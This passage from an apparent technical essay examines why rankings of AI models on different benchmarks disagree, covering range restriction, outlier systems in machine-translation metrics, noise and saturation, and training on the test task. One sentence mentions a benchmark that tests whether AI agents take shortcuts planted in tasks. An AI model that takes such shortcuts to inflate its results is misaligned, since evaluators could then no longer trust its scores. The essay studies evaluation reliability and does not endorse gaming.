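Benchmark panels rarely meet the second condition. People test a model because it is new, popular or available, and seldom because of its score on one proxy. Hunter and colleagues call this kind of selection indirect range restriction and say it is the more common case. The ordinary correction then leaves the estimate too low. They calculate that earlier reviews had underestimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25% for this reason. A corrected correlation between benchmarks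 may also be too low.

Unlike a university's pool of applicants, the set of "all models" has no definite limits. Adding a few hundred small models to the full panel would raise S and with it the corrected correlation, so an evaluator who makes the correction should say which models the full panel includes.

### Evidence from text retrieval

Researchers who evaluate search systems have dealt with this problem for years. In the comparison of human and automatic relevance judgements described earlier, tau fell from 0.89 for all 75 systems to 0.84 without the weakest 15. If we convert 0.89 into a Pearson correlation and assume normally distributed scores, the range restriction formula predicts a tau of about 0.86 for the top 60. A narrower range would explain more than half, but not all, of the fall.

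Range restriction explains a smaller share of the fall in tau when only the highest-ranked systems are kept. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* reports a tau of 0.51 for the top 20 systems and 0.56 for the top 15. The same calculation predicts about 0.78 for the top 20. Range restriction could account for the whole fall to 0.51 only if the standard deviation of the top 20's scores were about 18% of the full set's. That is possible, because very weak systems widen the full range, and anyone with the scores could check it.

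Noise may also have contributed, since the assessors judged only 27 queries by hand, as the paper acknowledges. Or the automatic judgements may be worse at telling good systems apart. The top system in the automatic ranking came fifth with the human assessors, and their top system came sixth in the automatic ranking. We can't tell from the tau values alone which explanation is right.

Retrieval researchers have often treated two rankings as equivalent if their tau is 0.9 or more, and as noticeably different if it is below 0.8. Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, warned that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than people had assumed. The same two judging methods will reach the 0.9 threshold on a panel with a wide range of scores but may miss it on a panel with a narrow range.

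Many of these researchers remove weak systems before they compute a correlation. In *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*, Ferro (2017) tested the effect of removing them. He built retrieval systems from every combination of a set of standard components, ran them on seven test collections, and correlated the rankings that eight evaluation measures produced. Removing the weak systems changed the values of tau but revealed little new about which measures resemble one another. The number of search topics affected the correlations more than the number of systems did.

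Ferro's result supports using correlations to compare several proxies on the same panel. A narrow range tends to lower all the values together, so the best proxy will probably still come out best. The result doesn't justify comparing this year's tau with last year's on a different panel, a comparison that most claims of falling agreement depend on.

### Outliers: the case of machine translation

Machine translation researchers use automatic metrics, programs that score a system's translations, as a less expensive substitute for human ratings, which they trust more. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared the two every year since 2007, usually with 10 to 15 translation systems per language pair. From 2014 it measured their agreement with Pearson's coefficient, partly because Spearman's penalised metrics heavily for swapping the order of systems with nearly identical scores.

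Pearson's coefficient has a weakness of its own. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-analysed the 2019 results and found that one or two very bad systems could create most of a correlation. For translation from English into German, 22 systems took part, two of them far from the rest. The correlations with human ratings were as follows:

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
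|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

BLEU, the oldest metric here, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. It looks almost as good as the newer YiSi-1 and ESIM across all 22 systems, but it is clearly worse without the outliers. YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source text instead, has a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across all 22 systems, but no correlation across the 20 that remain without the outliers. The 0.92 comes from giving a very bad system a low score, which is easy to do. For English into Kazakh, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when Mathur and colleagues removed two of the 11 systems.

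Here the outliers changed the comparison between metrics as well as the absolute values, whereas Ferro found that weak systems had little effect on such comparisons. The choice of coefficient probably explains much of this difference. Ferro used tau and a variant of it that gives more weight to the top ranks, and in both a very weak system counts only as one more system at the bottom, however low its score.

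Tau still depends on which models are included. Suppose ten models have a tau of 0.4 on two benchmarks, and an evaluator adds an eleventh that comes last on both. The new model forms ten pairs with the others, all of them concordant, and tau rises to 0.51. Adding a twelfth model that ranks below the eleventh on both benchmarks raises tau to 0.59, although tau among the original ten is still 0.4.

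An outlier can also hide agreement. On translation from Gujarati into English, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of −0.57 with human ratings over all 11 systems and 0.82 without the outlier, because it had scored the outlier wrongly. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers. They identify outliers from the human scores alone. They take each system's distance from the median score, divide it by 1.483 times the median of these distances, and set aside any system for which the result exceeds 2.5. A system that humans score high and a metric scores low may also look odd on a scatter plot, but it is evidence about the metric, and an evaluator should keep it.

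### The best translation systems

The 2019 organisers had also computed correlations for fewer and fewer of the best systems. The values fell for seven of 18 language pairs, and they approached zero or turned negative when only the top four systems were left. Metrics seemed to fail at comparing the best systems, where developers most needed them.

Mathur and colleagues doubted the organisers' result because the organisers had reduced the number of systems as they moved up the ranking, so both quality and sample size changed. Mathur and colleagues instead moved a window of fixed size, either four or eight systems, from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and found no consistent trend with quality. With a window of four, the correlations varied widely. For German into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although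 the two groups share three systems.

If metrics fail on excellent translations, the correlation should also fall most in the four language pairs where the best systems were close to human quality. As the comparison narrowed to fewer top systems, the correlation fell in two of these pairs, stayed level in one and rose in the other. It also fell for English into Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality. Mathur and colleagues concluded that there were too few systems to tell whether metrics become less reliable as translation improves. Their analysis doesn't rule this out, but it shows that a low correlation among the top four systems is very weak evidence for it.

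Later practice moved slowly towards counting pairs. The 2020 competition kept Pearson's coefficient. In *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020), the translation company Unbabel, one of the entrants, cited the problem with outliers and proposed a pairwise tau for comparing whole systems. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) recommended pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the right order, and noted that tau is the same quantity on a different scale. *Ties Matter* (2023) reported that WMT had begun to use this kind of measure for whole systems.

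That year's competition nevertheless gave a quarter of the final weight to Pearson's coefficient over whole systems. *GEMBA-MQM* (2023) objects that outliers distort this coefficient and that some comparisons had only 12 systems. Soft pairwise accuracy, a refinement from *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024), gives steadier results than ordinary pairwise accuracy when the number of systems changes.

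These changes to the coefficient limit how much a single terrible system can distort the correlation, but pairs of similar systems remain harder to order than pairs of very different ones, so the choice of systems still affects it.

### Panels that span many years

Mixing models from many years widens a panel, as outliers do in a more extreme way, and pushes correlations up. Epoch AI warns about this in the notes to its comparison of benchmarks. METR's time-horizon series runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart come out in the same order on almost any benchmark, because the newer ones are better at nearly everything. Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models follow long stories, includes only models released since December 2024, so it has few such pairs to raise its correlations.

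A simple model shows how large the effect can be (the numbers are invented). Suppose that among models released at the same time, scores on two benchmarks have a correlation of only 0.3. Suppose also that the average model improves on both benchmarks every year by one standard deviation of the spread among such contemporaries. If release dates are spread evenly over L years, their variance is L²/12, and the correlation over the whole panel is

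r = (L²/12 + 0.3) / (L²/12 + 1).

The correlation is 0.83 for a six-year panel and 0.35 for a one-year panel, which convert to tau values of roughly 0.62 and 0.23. The benchmarks are related in the same way in both panels, so the whole difference comes from the length of time each panel covers.

A long period inflates a correlation only if both benchmarks cover it, because the correlation uses only the models they share. METR's series can be compared over a long period with another benchmark that includes old models, but only over a short period with Fiction.liveBench. Two correlations in the same table can therefore cover very different periods, even when both involve the same benchmark. Epoch AI adds that many of its figures are based on few models, which evaluators did not choose at random.

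Model size has much the same effect as release date. For example, many of the pairs among Qian and colleagues' 11 models consist of a small model and one many times larger, and most benchmarks will order such a pair correctly.

A wide panel of models is appropriate for testing whether models that are much better on the proxy are usually better on the trusted benchmark too. Choosing among this year's models requires the correlation among models released around the same time. So does testing whether two abilities are distinct, which is why some factor analyses first remove the shared trend over time.

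### How a change of panel looks like a decline

Leaderboards frequently change their panels of models. A new version often includes only current models, and the old ones are never run on it. Cost is one reason. When one run of an agentic benchmark costs hundreds of dollars, few people will pay to test a model that no one uses any more.

Suppose, in the invented example above, that a leaderboard covers six years of models and its successor covers only the most recent year. Tau would fall from 0.62 to 0.23 even though the correlation among models of the same age stayed at 0.3. An analyst who compared the two taus might well conclude, wrongly, that the two abilities had become less closely related. The successor will probably also have fewer models, so its tau could easily be well above or below 0.23 by chance.

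Changing the kind of system on a panel can affect the correlation as much as changing the panel's range. BLEU has stayed mostly the same since 2002, but Mathur and colleagues note that its correlation with human ratings for English and German shifted from year to year between 2006 and 2016. The correlation was low for most of 2006 to 2012, possibly because the competition then included strong rule-based systems, which human judges liked and BLEU scored poorly. By 2016 few such systems remained, and statistical systems outperformed most of them. In recent years, when most entrants have been neural systems, most metrics have correlated highly with human ratings. If that explanation is right, BLEU's correlation improved because the panel had fewer systems that BLEU scored too low, not because BLEU got better. A correlation from those later years would have been a poor guide to how accurately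 BLEU would score a new rule-based system.

A changing panel can also hide a real decline in the correlation. If a leaderboard never removes a model, its panel covers a longer period every year, and the growing number of easy comparisons between old and new models raises the correlation. In the same invented example, the correlation over the whole panel rises from 0.83 to 0.88 if the panel grows from six years to eight, even if the correlation among contemporaries drops from 0.3 to zero for models from the last two years. Among those models, the two benchmarks then share only the general improvement over time.

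## How noise and score ceilings lower agreement

Agreement can fall even when the panel stays the same, because benchmark scores contain noise. A model's score depends partly on which questions the benchmark includes, randomness in the model's answers, the wording of the prompt and grading mistakes. The ranking is stable when these effects are small compared with the real differences between models' scores. As scores approach the maximum, those differences shrink and noise determines more of the order.

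### The attenuation formula

Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects real differences between models, not noise:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance).

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman, who also gave his name to the rank coefficient, worked out how far noise lowers a correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the proxy × reliability of the trusted benchmark).

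The true r is the correlation the two benchmarks would have if their scores had no noise. Independent noise adds to the variance of each benchmark's scores but not to the covariance between them. Because r is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, noise pulls the measured r toward zero.

Suppose a proxy has 200 questions and a true r of 0.9 with a trusted benchmark, whose reliability is also 0.9. A model that answers a share p of the proxy's questions correctly has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/200). At an average score of 60%, that is about 3.5 points, or a noise variance of 12. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the proxy's reliability is 100/(100 + 12), or 0.89. The observed r is then 0.9 × √(0.89 × 0.9), or 0.81.

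Now suppose that the models improve until they average 95%, and the standard deviation of their true scores falls to 1 point. The standard error also falls, to about 1.5 points, because scores vary less by chance when a model gets nearly everything right, but the true spread has fallen much further. Reliability is now 1/(1 + 2.375), or 0.30, and the observed r is 0.9 × √(0.30 × 0.9), or 0.47.

| | Average 60% | Average 95% |
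|---|---|---|
| True spread (standard deviation) | 10 points | 1 point |
| Standard error of a score | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Reliability of the proxy | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| True r | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Observed r | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Approximate tau | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Pairs in the same order | 80% | 65% |

The underlying relation between the two benchmarks is the same in both columns. (In practice the average often rises partly because weak models leave the panel, and then range restriction lowers the true correlation as well.)

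A ceiling lowers rank agreement by shrinking the gaps between models' scores until they are smaller than the noise. Without noise, if a ceiling squeezed a 30-point range of true scores into 3 points, every model would keep its rank and tau would not change. Adding questions can fix the problem, but the proxy would need about 4,000 questions instead of 200 to bring reliability in the second column back to 0.89.

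The standard errors above probably overstate the noise that matters for ranking. All the models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard selection lowers every score but mostly preserves their order. Only luck that favours one model over another affects the ranking, so it is better to estimate reliability from the models' actual answers.

### Estimating reliability and correcting for it

The usual estimate splits the questions into two halves and correlates the models' scores on them. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for length. If a test has reliability R, a test k times as long has reliability

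kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

For the proxy at 95%, two halves of 100 questions would correlate at only about 0.17. With k = 2, the formula gives 0.30 for the full test, and making that test 20 times longer gives 0.89 again.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for attenuation. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies this correction to Spearman correlations, using split-half reliabilities. In the worked example, it raises the correlation from 0.47 back to 0.90.

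The corrected correlation is very sensitive to errors in the reliabilities. If the evaluator had estimated the proxy's reliability at 0.20 instead of 0.30, it would have been 1.11, which is impossible. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which corrects correlations between human personality and attitude scales, caps such values at 1. *Measured or Real?* (2026) corrected the correlation between two measures computed for training images, separately for each of 100 image classes, and the absolute value exceeded 1 in 70 of them.

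The paper's remedy is to correct a correlation only when the estimated reliability passes a statistical check. Correction then helps if there is enough data to estimate reliability well. In a simulation with 500 units, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. In a benchmark comparison, the units are models, and most panels have a few dozen at best. A corrected correlation from such a panel can show that noise might explain a low value, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a true correlation of, say, 0.9 from one of 0.7.

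### The self-agreement ceiling

An alternative to the correction is to measure a benchmark's self-agreement ceiling, which is how well it agrees with a second sample of the same kind of questions. If a proxy's tau with the trusted benchmark is 0.6, and a new, equally large set of trusted questions would also reach only 0.6, the low tau is no evidence that the proxy and the benchmark test different things.

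Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark suites for questions relevant to a use that someone describes in ordinary words. They wanted to know whether the questions it finds rank models as a dedicated benchmark for that use does. Since the tool may return few questions, a low tau could come from the small sample alone. Their procedure, which they ran with eight models, has three steps:

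1. Draw a random subset of the dedicated benchmark, as large as the set of retrieved questions. Rank the models on it, and compute tau with the ranking from the full benchmark. The average over 50 draws is the ceiling.
2. Compute tau between the retrieved questions and random subsets of the dedicated benchmark of the same size, again averaging over 50 draws.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. A large difference suggests that the two sets of questions disagree by more than small samples would explain.

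The difference was small for some uses but large enough to reverse rankings for others. For instance, the models that did best on a multiple-choice quiz about Hinduism could come nearly last on text-completion questions about the same subject.

The subtraction makes the retrieved questions look slightly worse than they are. The first step compares a small sample with a full benchmark that contains it, whereas the second compares two separate small samples, so noise lowers the second tau more. The difference would tend to be positive even if both sets tested exactly the same ability. Diddee and colleagues also report the agreement between equally small subsets of the dedicated benchmark, which is a fairer upper limit for the second tau.

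The proxy can correlate more strongly with the trusted benchmark than with a second sample of itself, because the trusted benchmark has far less noise. At a score of 95%, two 200-question samples of the proxy would have a correlation of only 0.30, but the proxy's correlation with the trusted benchmark is 0.47. Even if the two benchmarks measured perfectly related abilities, their correlation would be at most √(0.30 × 0.9), or 0.52, where 0.9 is the trusted benchmark's reliability.

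*STRABLE* (2026) adds a measure of uncertainty to the ceiling. It tests 445 machine-learning pipelines on 108 tables of data from eight fields, such as commerce and education. To see whether a field ranks pipelines unusually, it calculates the tau between that field's ranking and the full benchmark's, then compares it with the taus of 200 random sets of the same number of tables. Food, with six tables, had a tau of 0.27, below the range that contains 95% of the random sets. Education was borderline at 0.54, and the other fields fell inside their ranges. Even a tau as low as 0.54 may be little lower than that of a random set with equally few tables.

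### How agreement grows with the size of a test

*STRABLE* also derives how agreement depends on a benchmark's size. Let Δ be the true gap between two models, σ the noise in one model's result on a single dataset, and N the number of datasets. If the noise is normal and independent, a benchmark orders the pair correctly with probability

Φ(Δ√N / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two independent benchmarks of size N agree on the pair when both are right or both are wrong. Averaging over all pairs gives the expected tau. As N grows large, the expected disagreement, 1 − tau, shrinks in proportion to

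exp(−Δ²N / 4σ²) / √N,

where Δ is now the smallest gap between any two models in the panel. The decline is exponential, and the hardest pair to separate sets its rate, because by then the benchmarks already agree on all the others. A fuller version of the model replaces the gap with the ratio of gap to noise, since two models with very different strengths may need many datasets even if their average scores are far apart.

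The same reasoning applies to single questions. If two independent versions of the 200-question proxy each have an average score of 60%, they rank two models with a true gap of 5 points in the same order about 74% of the time. With 800 questions each, that rises to 96%. For a gap of 1 point, the same increase in questions raises agreement only from 51% to 55%, which is still close to the 50% expected by chance.

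Real panels contain many close pairs, so they stay far from the exponential regime. *STRABLE* measures a tau of about 0.86 between two separate sets of 54 tables and extrapolates to about 0.90 for two sets of 108. Doubling the size removes only about 30% of the disagreement, as expected if disagreement is inversely proportional to the square root of N. The estimated tau between the 108-table ranking and one from unlimited tables is higher, at 0.93, because only the 108-table ranking contains noise.

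Very small tests rank models much less reliably. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) studied small subsets that stand in for a full benchmark. With ten questions from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, nearly all the methods for selecting questions failed to rank two models reliably unless their scores on the full benchmark differed by almost 15 points. Once a subset has about 250 questions, choosing them at random works about as well as using these methods.

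AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so if a model can solve half of such problems, its score has a standard error of 9 percentage points. *Benchmark^2* measures how well AIME separates models and reports a bootstrap interval of 0.54 to 1.19 for that measure.

### Ties, floors and faulty questions

Short or nearly solved tests also produce ties. Suppose a trusted benchmark ranks five models without ties, but on the proxy the four strongest get every question right and the weakest doesn't. Six of the ten pairs tie, and the other four are concordant. Tau-a is 0.4 and tau-b is 4/√(4 × 10), or 0.63. The ceiling lowers agreement without any noise, even though the proxy puts no pair in the wrong order.

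In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a question's power to separate AI models as greatest when its difficulty matches the ability of the strongest current models, and declining as the question gets easier or harder. A question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help rank them. As models improve, the useful questions become a smaller and harder part of a fixed test. If 450 of 500 questions are easy for every model on the panel, the ranking depends on the other 50.

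Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, have gone from near the floor to near the ceiling. At its launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5% of 50 problems, so solving one more problem could move a model past most of the others. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, because guessing among four options gives 25%. On 200 questions, the standard error at 25% is 3.1 points, twice as large as at 95%, so models near the guessing level are especially hard to rank.

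Faulty questions lower the score ceiling. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%, and a model can score higher only by matching the key's errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, accompanied an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

SWE-bench Verified has a similar fault in its automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, those that models often failed. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, in The Decoder, reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote correct code for every task but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%.

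### How common saturation is

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer reliably separates the strongest models, usually because they score near its maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, February 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that developers cite in their own reports, and looked for the benchmark properties that predict it.

Their saturation index uses the top five scores on a benchmark's leaderboard. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap, which gives a ratio R, and then compute

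index = exp(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

On MATH-500, for example, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so each missed between four and nine of the 500 problems, and the index was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the top five scores spanned 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

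The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, which treats the 500 problems of MATH-500 as if they were about 22. With all 500, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14, which they would call low, even though the gap between first and fifth place would still not be statistically significant. When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a Spearman correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence of how saturated benchmarks are relative to each other than of how many are saturated.

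The index also doesn't quite match their definition, which requires the top scores to be close together and near the benchmark's ceiling. They use the term stagnation for scores that are close together but well below the ceiling. But they take the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model always counts as being at the ceiling. LiveBench, whose developers update it regularly, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%. The distinction matters little for rank agreement at any one time, since the ranking within a cluster of scores is unreliable wherever the cluster lies. It matters over time, because a better model can score well above a cluster at 79% but not above one at 99%.

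Akhtar and colleagues then tested which properties of a benchmark go with saturation:

- **Age.** Among benchmarks up to two years old, 43% were highly saturated, against 55% of those over five years old. The trend was not significant alone, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression with all the properties.
- **Number of questions.** Larger tests were less saturated, the other consistent result. Part of this follows from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index.
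- **Private questions.** Hiding the test questions made no visible difference. Only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, however, which is too few to rule out a benefit.
- **Answer format.** Multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks were about equally saturated.
- **Language.** Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which largely explains the difference.
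- **Authorship.** Benchmarks by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, although the groups differ in age enough to leave some doubt.

Popularity, which they measured by citations, had no significant effect once they allowed for age.

### When only one benchmark saturates

Low reliability in either benchmark lowers the observed correlation between them. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores for 34 models from ten developers, up to March 2026. Most of the scores were reported by the developers themselves. The Pearson correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.72 across all 34 models. Among the top five coding models, scores span 1.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.1 points on GPQA Diamond.

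The second number, the spread of the science scores, may be too small. Amin's table lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 79.6 on coding and 74.1 on science. If that model is one of the five, the science scores span about 20 points. The contrast between the two benchmarks remains either way.

With 500 tasks and scores near 80%, the difference between two models on SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The whole span of 1.3 points is well within that. Three of the models show the effect on rankings:

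| Model | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 87.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 94.3 |

The two benchmarks rank these models in opposite orders, so tau is −1. This is weak evidence of a trade-off between coding and scientific reasoning, because the coding scores differ by only 0.3 points, or one or two tasks out of 500, and another run could reverse the coding order.

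The cluster near 80% was also temporary, which makes it stagnation in Akhtar and colleagues' terms. Amin lists Claude Opus 4.7, released after the March cut-off, at 87.6, nearly 7 points above the previous best. That score is also above the roughly 84% that the faulty tests would seem to allow. Some models may therefore pass those tests because the code repositories were in their training data, a problem OpenAI also raised.

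If the trusted benchmark saturates too, the observed correlation falls further, because the reductions from the two benchmarks multiply. In the worked example, if the trusted benchmark's reliability fell from 0.9 to 0.30, the observed r would fall from 0.47 to 0.27.

### Which benchmarks are saturated now

Akhtar and colleagues' list has already aged. By October 2026 several benchmarks that once separated the best models no longer do:

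- **FrontierMath Tier 4.** Epoch AI declared it saturated in September, after GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no AI system had managed.
- **ARC-AGI.** Akhtar and colleagues named this set of visual puzzles as one that had stayed unsaturated for years. On its first version, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, has since verified 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.
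- **SWE-bench Verified.** Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September. Its scores can still rise, but a difference near the top may reflect faulty tests or earlier exposure to the code as much as skill.

ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, shows that saturation can depend on the software around the model. The best score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation published in September, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30% in July. The benchmark still separates these models widely with the standard software, but if all the models being compared scored about 99.9%, it could barely rank them.

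### What noise does not excuse

Even when noise fully explains a fall in agreement, the proxy may be useless for ranking the newest models. In the worked example, the true correlation stays at 0.9, but at an average score of 95% the proxy orders only 65% of pairs of models the same way as the trusted benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. Correcting for attenuation raises the estimated correlation between the benchmarks but leaves each model's score as noisy as before, so it doesn't help an evaluator decide which of two models scoring 94% and 96% is better.

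A saturated proxy benchmark can still identify a model that is far weaker than the rest. To rank the top models, an evaluator needs harder questions, many more questions, or evidence beyond the final score, such as transcripts of the models' attempts.

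## How unequal training for the test breaks up rankings

Two models of equal ability can get different scores on a benchmark because one developer trained for that kind of test and the other did not. If developers prepare their models for some benchmarks but not others, the benchmarks will rank the models differently. A longer test does not reduce this disagreement, because it is not noise.

### Leaked items and training on the test task

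Leakage, or contamination, occurs when a model's training data include a benchmark's test items. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, lists several forms. The items may appear word for word, in a paraphrase that text matching misses, or inside another dataset derived from the benchmark.

Training on the test task means training on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks, but not on its actual items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and stress that the practice is not misconduct. Qwen's developers, for instance, included instructions and answers in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. The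 developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining data by checking how different mixes affected benchmark scores, which can favour a benchmark even if no one writes practice questions for it.

Screening training data for leaked test items does not prevent training on the same kind of task. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks that mean the same thing. The benchmarks include three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on work in a command-line terminal. A terminal task that passes all three checks is a new problem, but it still gives a model practice at the kind of work Terminal-Bench tests.

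When an evaluator replaces leaked questions with new ones of the same kind, a model that only memorised the leaked questions loses its advantage, but a model trained on the test task keeps its advantage.

### How uneven preparation changes the order

Suppose that a proxy and a trusted benchmark measure exactly the same ability, without any noise, so tau is 1. The models' abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. Now half of the developers, whose models are no better or worse than the rest, train for the proxy and gain 12 points on it. (All these figures are invented.)

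Two models prepared for the proxy keep their order, and so do two unprepared ones. In a mixed pair, the prepared model overtakes a better one on the proxy if their true gap is less than 12 points. This happens in 30% of mixed pairs. Mixed pairs are about half of all pairs, so 15% of pairs change order and tau falls to 0.70. If the other developers also train for the proxy, tau returns to 1.

The self-agreement ceiling does not reveal the problem, because a second sample of proxy questions would rank the models in the same order as the first. Preparation can also leave agreement between two benchmarks unchanged. If both use the same format and the training adds 12 points on each, their rankings will still match perfectly, but both will diverge from the ranking on a third benchmark in another format.

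### Older and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models (those without instruction training), with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, roughly when developers' reports began to mention practices that might amount to training on the test task. They then fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power spent on pretraining, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, r is the accuracy of guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.

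The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same further training (fine-tuning) on similar tasks, using about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K. Both leads fell to about half a point.

They also changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, from "cloze" to multiple choice, while keeping the questions. In the cloze format, the model's answer is whichever option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks one.

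| Benchmark and format | Newer models' lead (points) | Lead after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, cloze | about 0 | not tested |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12 | about 1 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | about 1 | not tested |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11 | about 1 |

Both formats used the same questions, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the newer models' lead. On MMLU, the reverse switch, from multiple choice to cloze, shrank their lead from 7 points to less than 1. The ranking of a panel that mixes older and newer models will therefore depend on the format.

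As a check, they fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. After they fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the lead again fell to less than 1 point, so the method can remove an advantage whose cause is known.

### The same training before every test

Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to rank agreement in a procedure they call train-before-test. They took 61 models from six families, none larger than 14 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each benchmark, they trained for five passes on up to 50,000 examples from its training set. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. To save memory, they trained a small set of added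 weights rather than the whole model.

As described earlier, the mean tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs. Among mathematics benchmarks it rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Benchmarks from different fields then agreed almost as well as benchmarks from the same field.

NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, changed the most. Its mean tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74 after fine-tuning. Qwen1.5-14B, one of the largest models, rose from 50th out of 61, among much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, to 14th. (Both placings come from rankings that Zhang and colleagues adjusted to show only statistically significant differences.) NQ-Open is one of only two benchmarks in the study on which models write their own answers, so an unfamiliar format is a plausible reason for the model's low rank before fine-tuning.

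Showing each model five solved examples in the prompt, a much lighter form of preparation, raised the mean tau only to 0.61. Noise explains little of the remaining improvement. Tau-b still rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when Zhang and colleagues treated statistically insignificant differences as ties, and tau rose from 0.51 to 0.80 across the ten benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions.

The single dimension that best summarises the table of scores explained 70% of the variance before fine-tuning and 86% after it, and models with more pretraining compute tended to score higher on that dimension. If this pattern holds more widely, some of the extra dimensions that factor analyses find in scores taken without such fine-tuning may come from differences in how well models were prepared for each test.

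### Perplexity as a check

Fine-tuning every model on the same data might create the agreement. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured the models' perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, on Wikipedia articles, arXiv abstracts and Stack Exchange questions from 2025. All the models came out before then, so none could have seen these texts in pretraining. The researchers left out the Gemma models because their software gave unreliable values for them.

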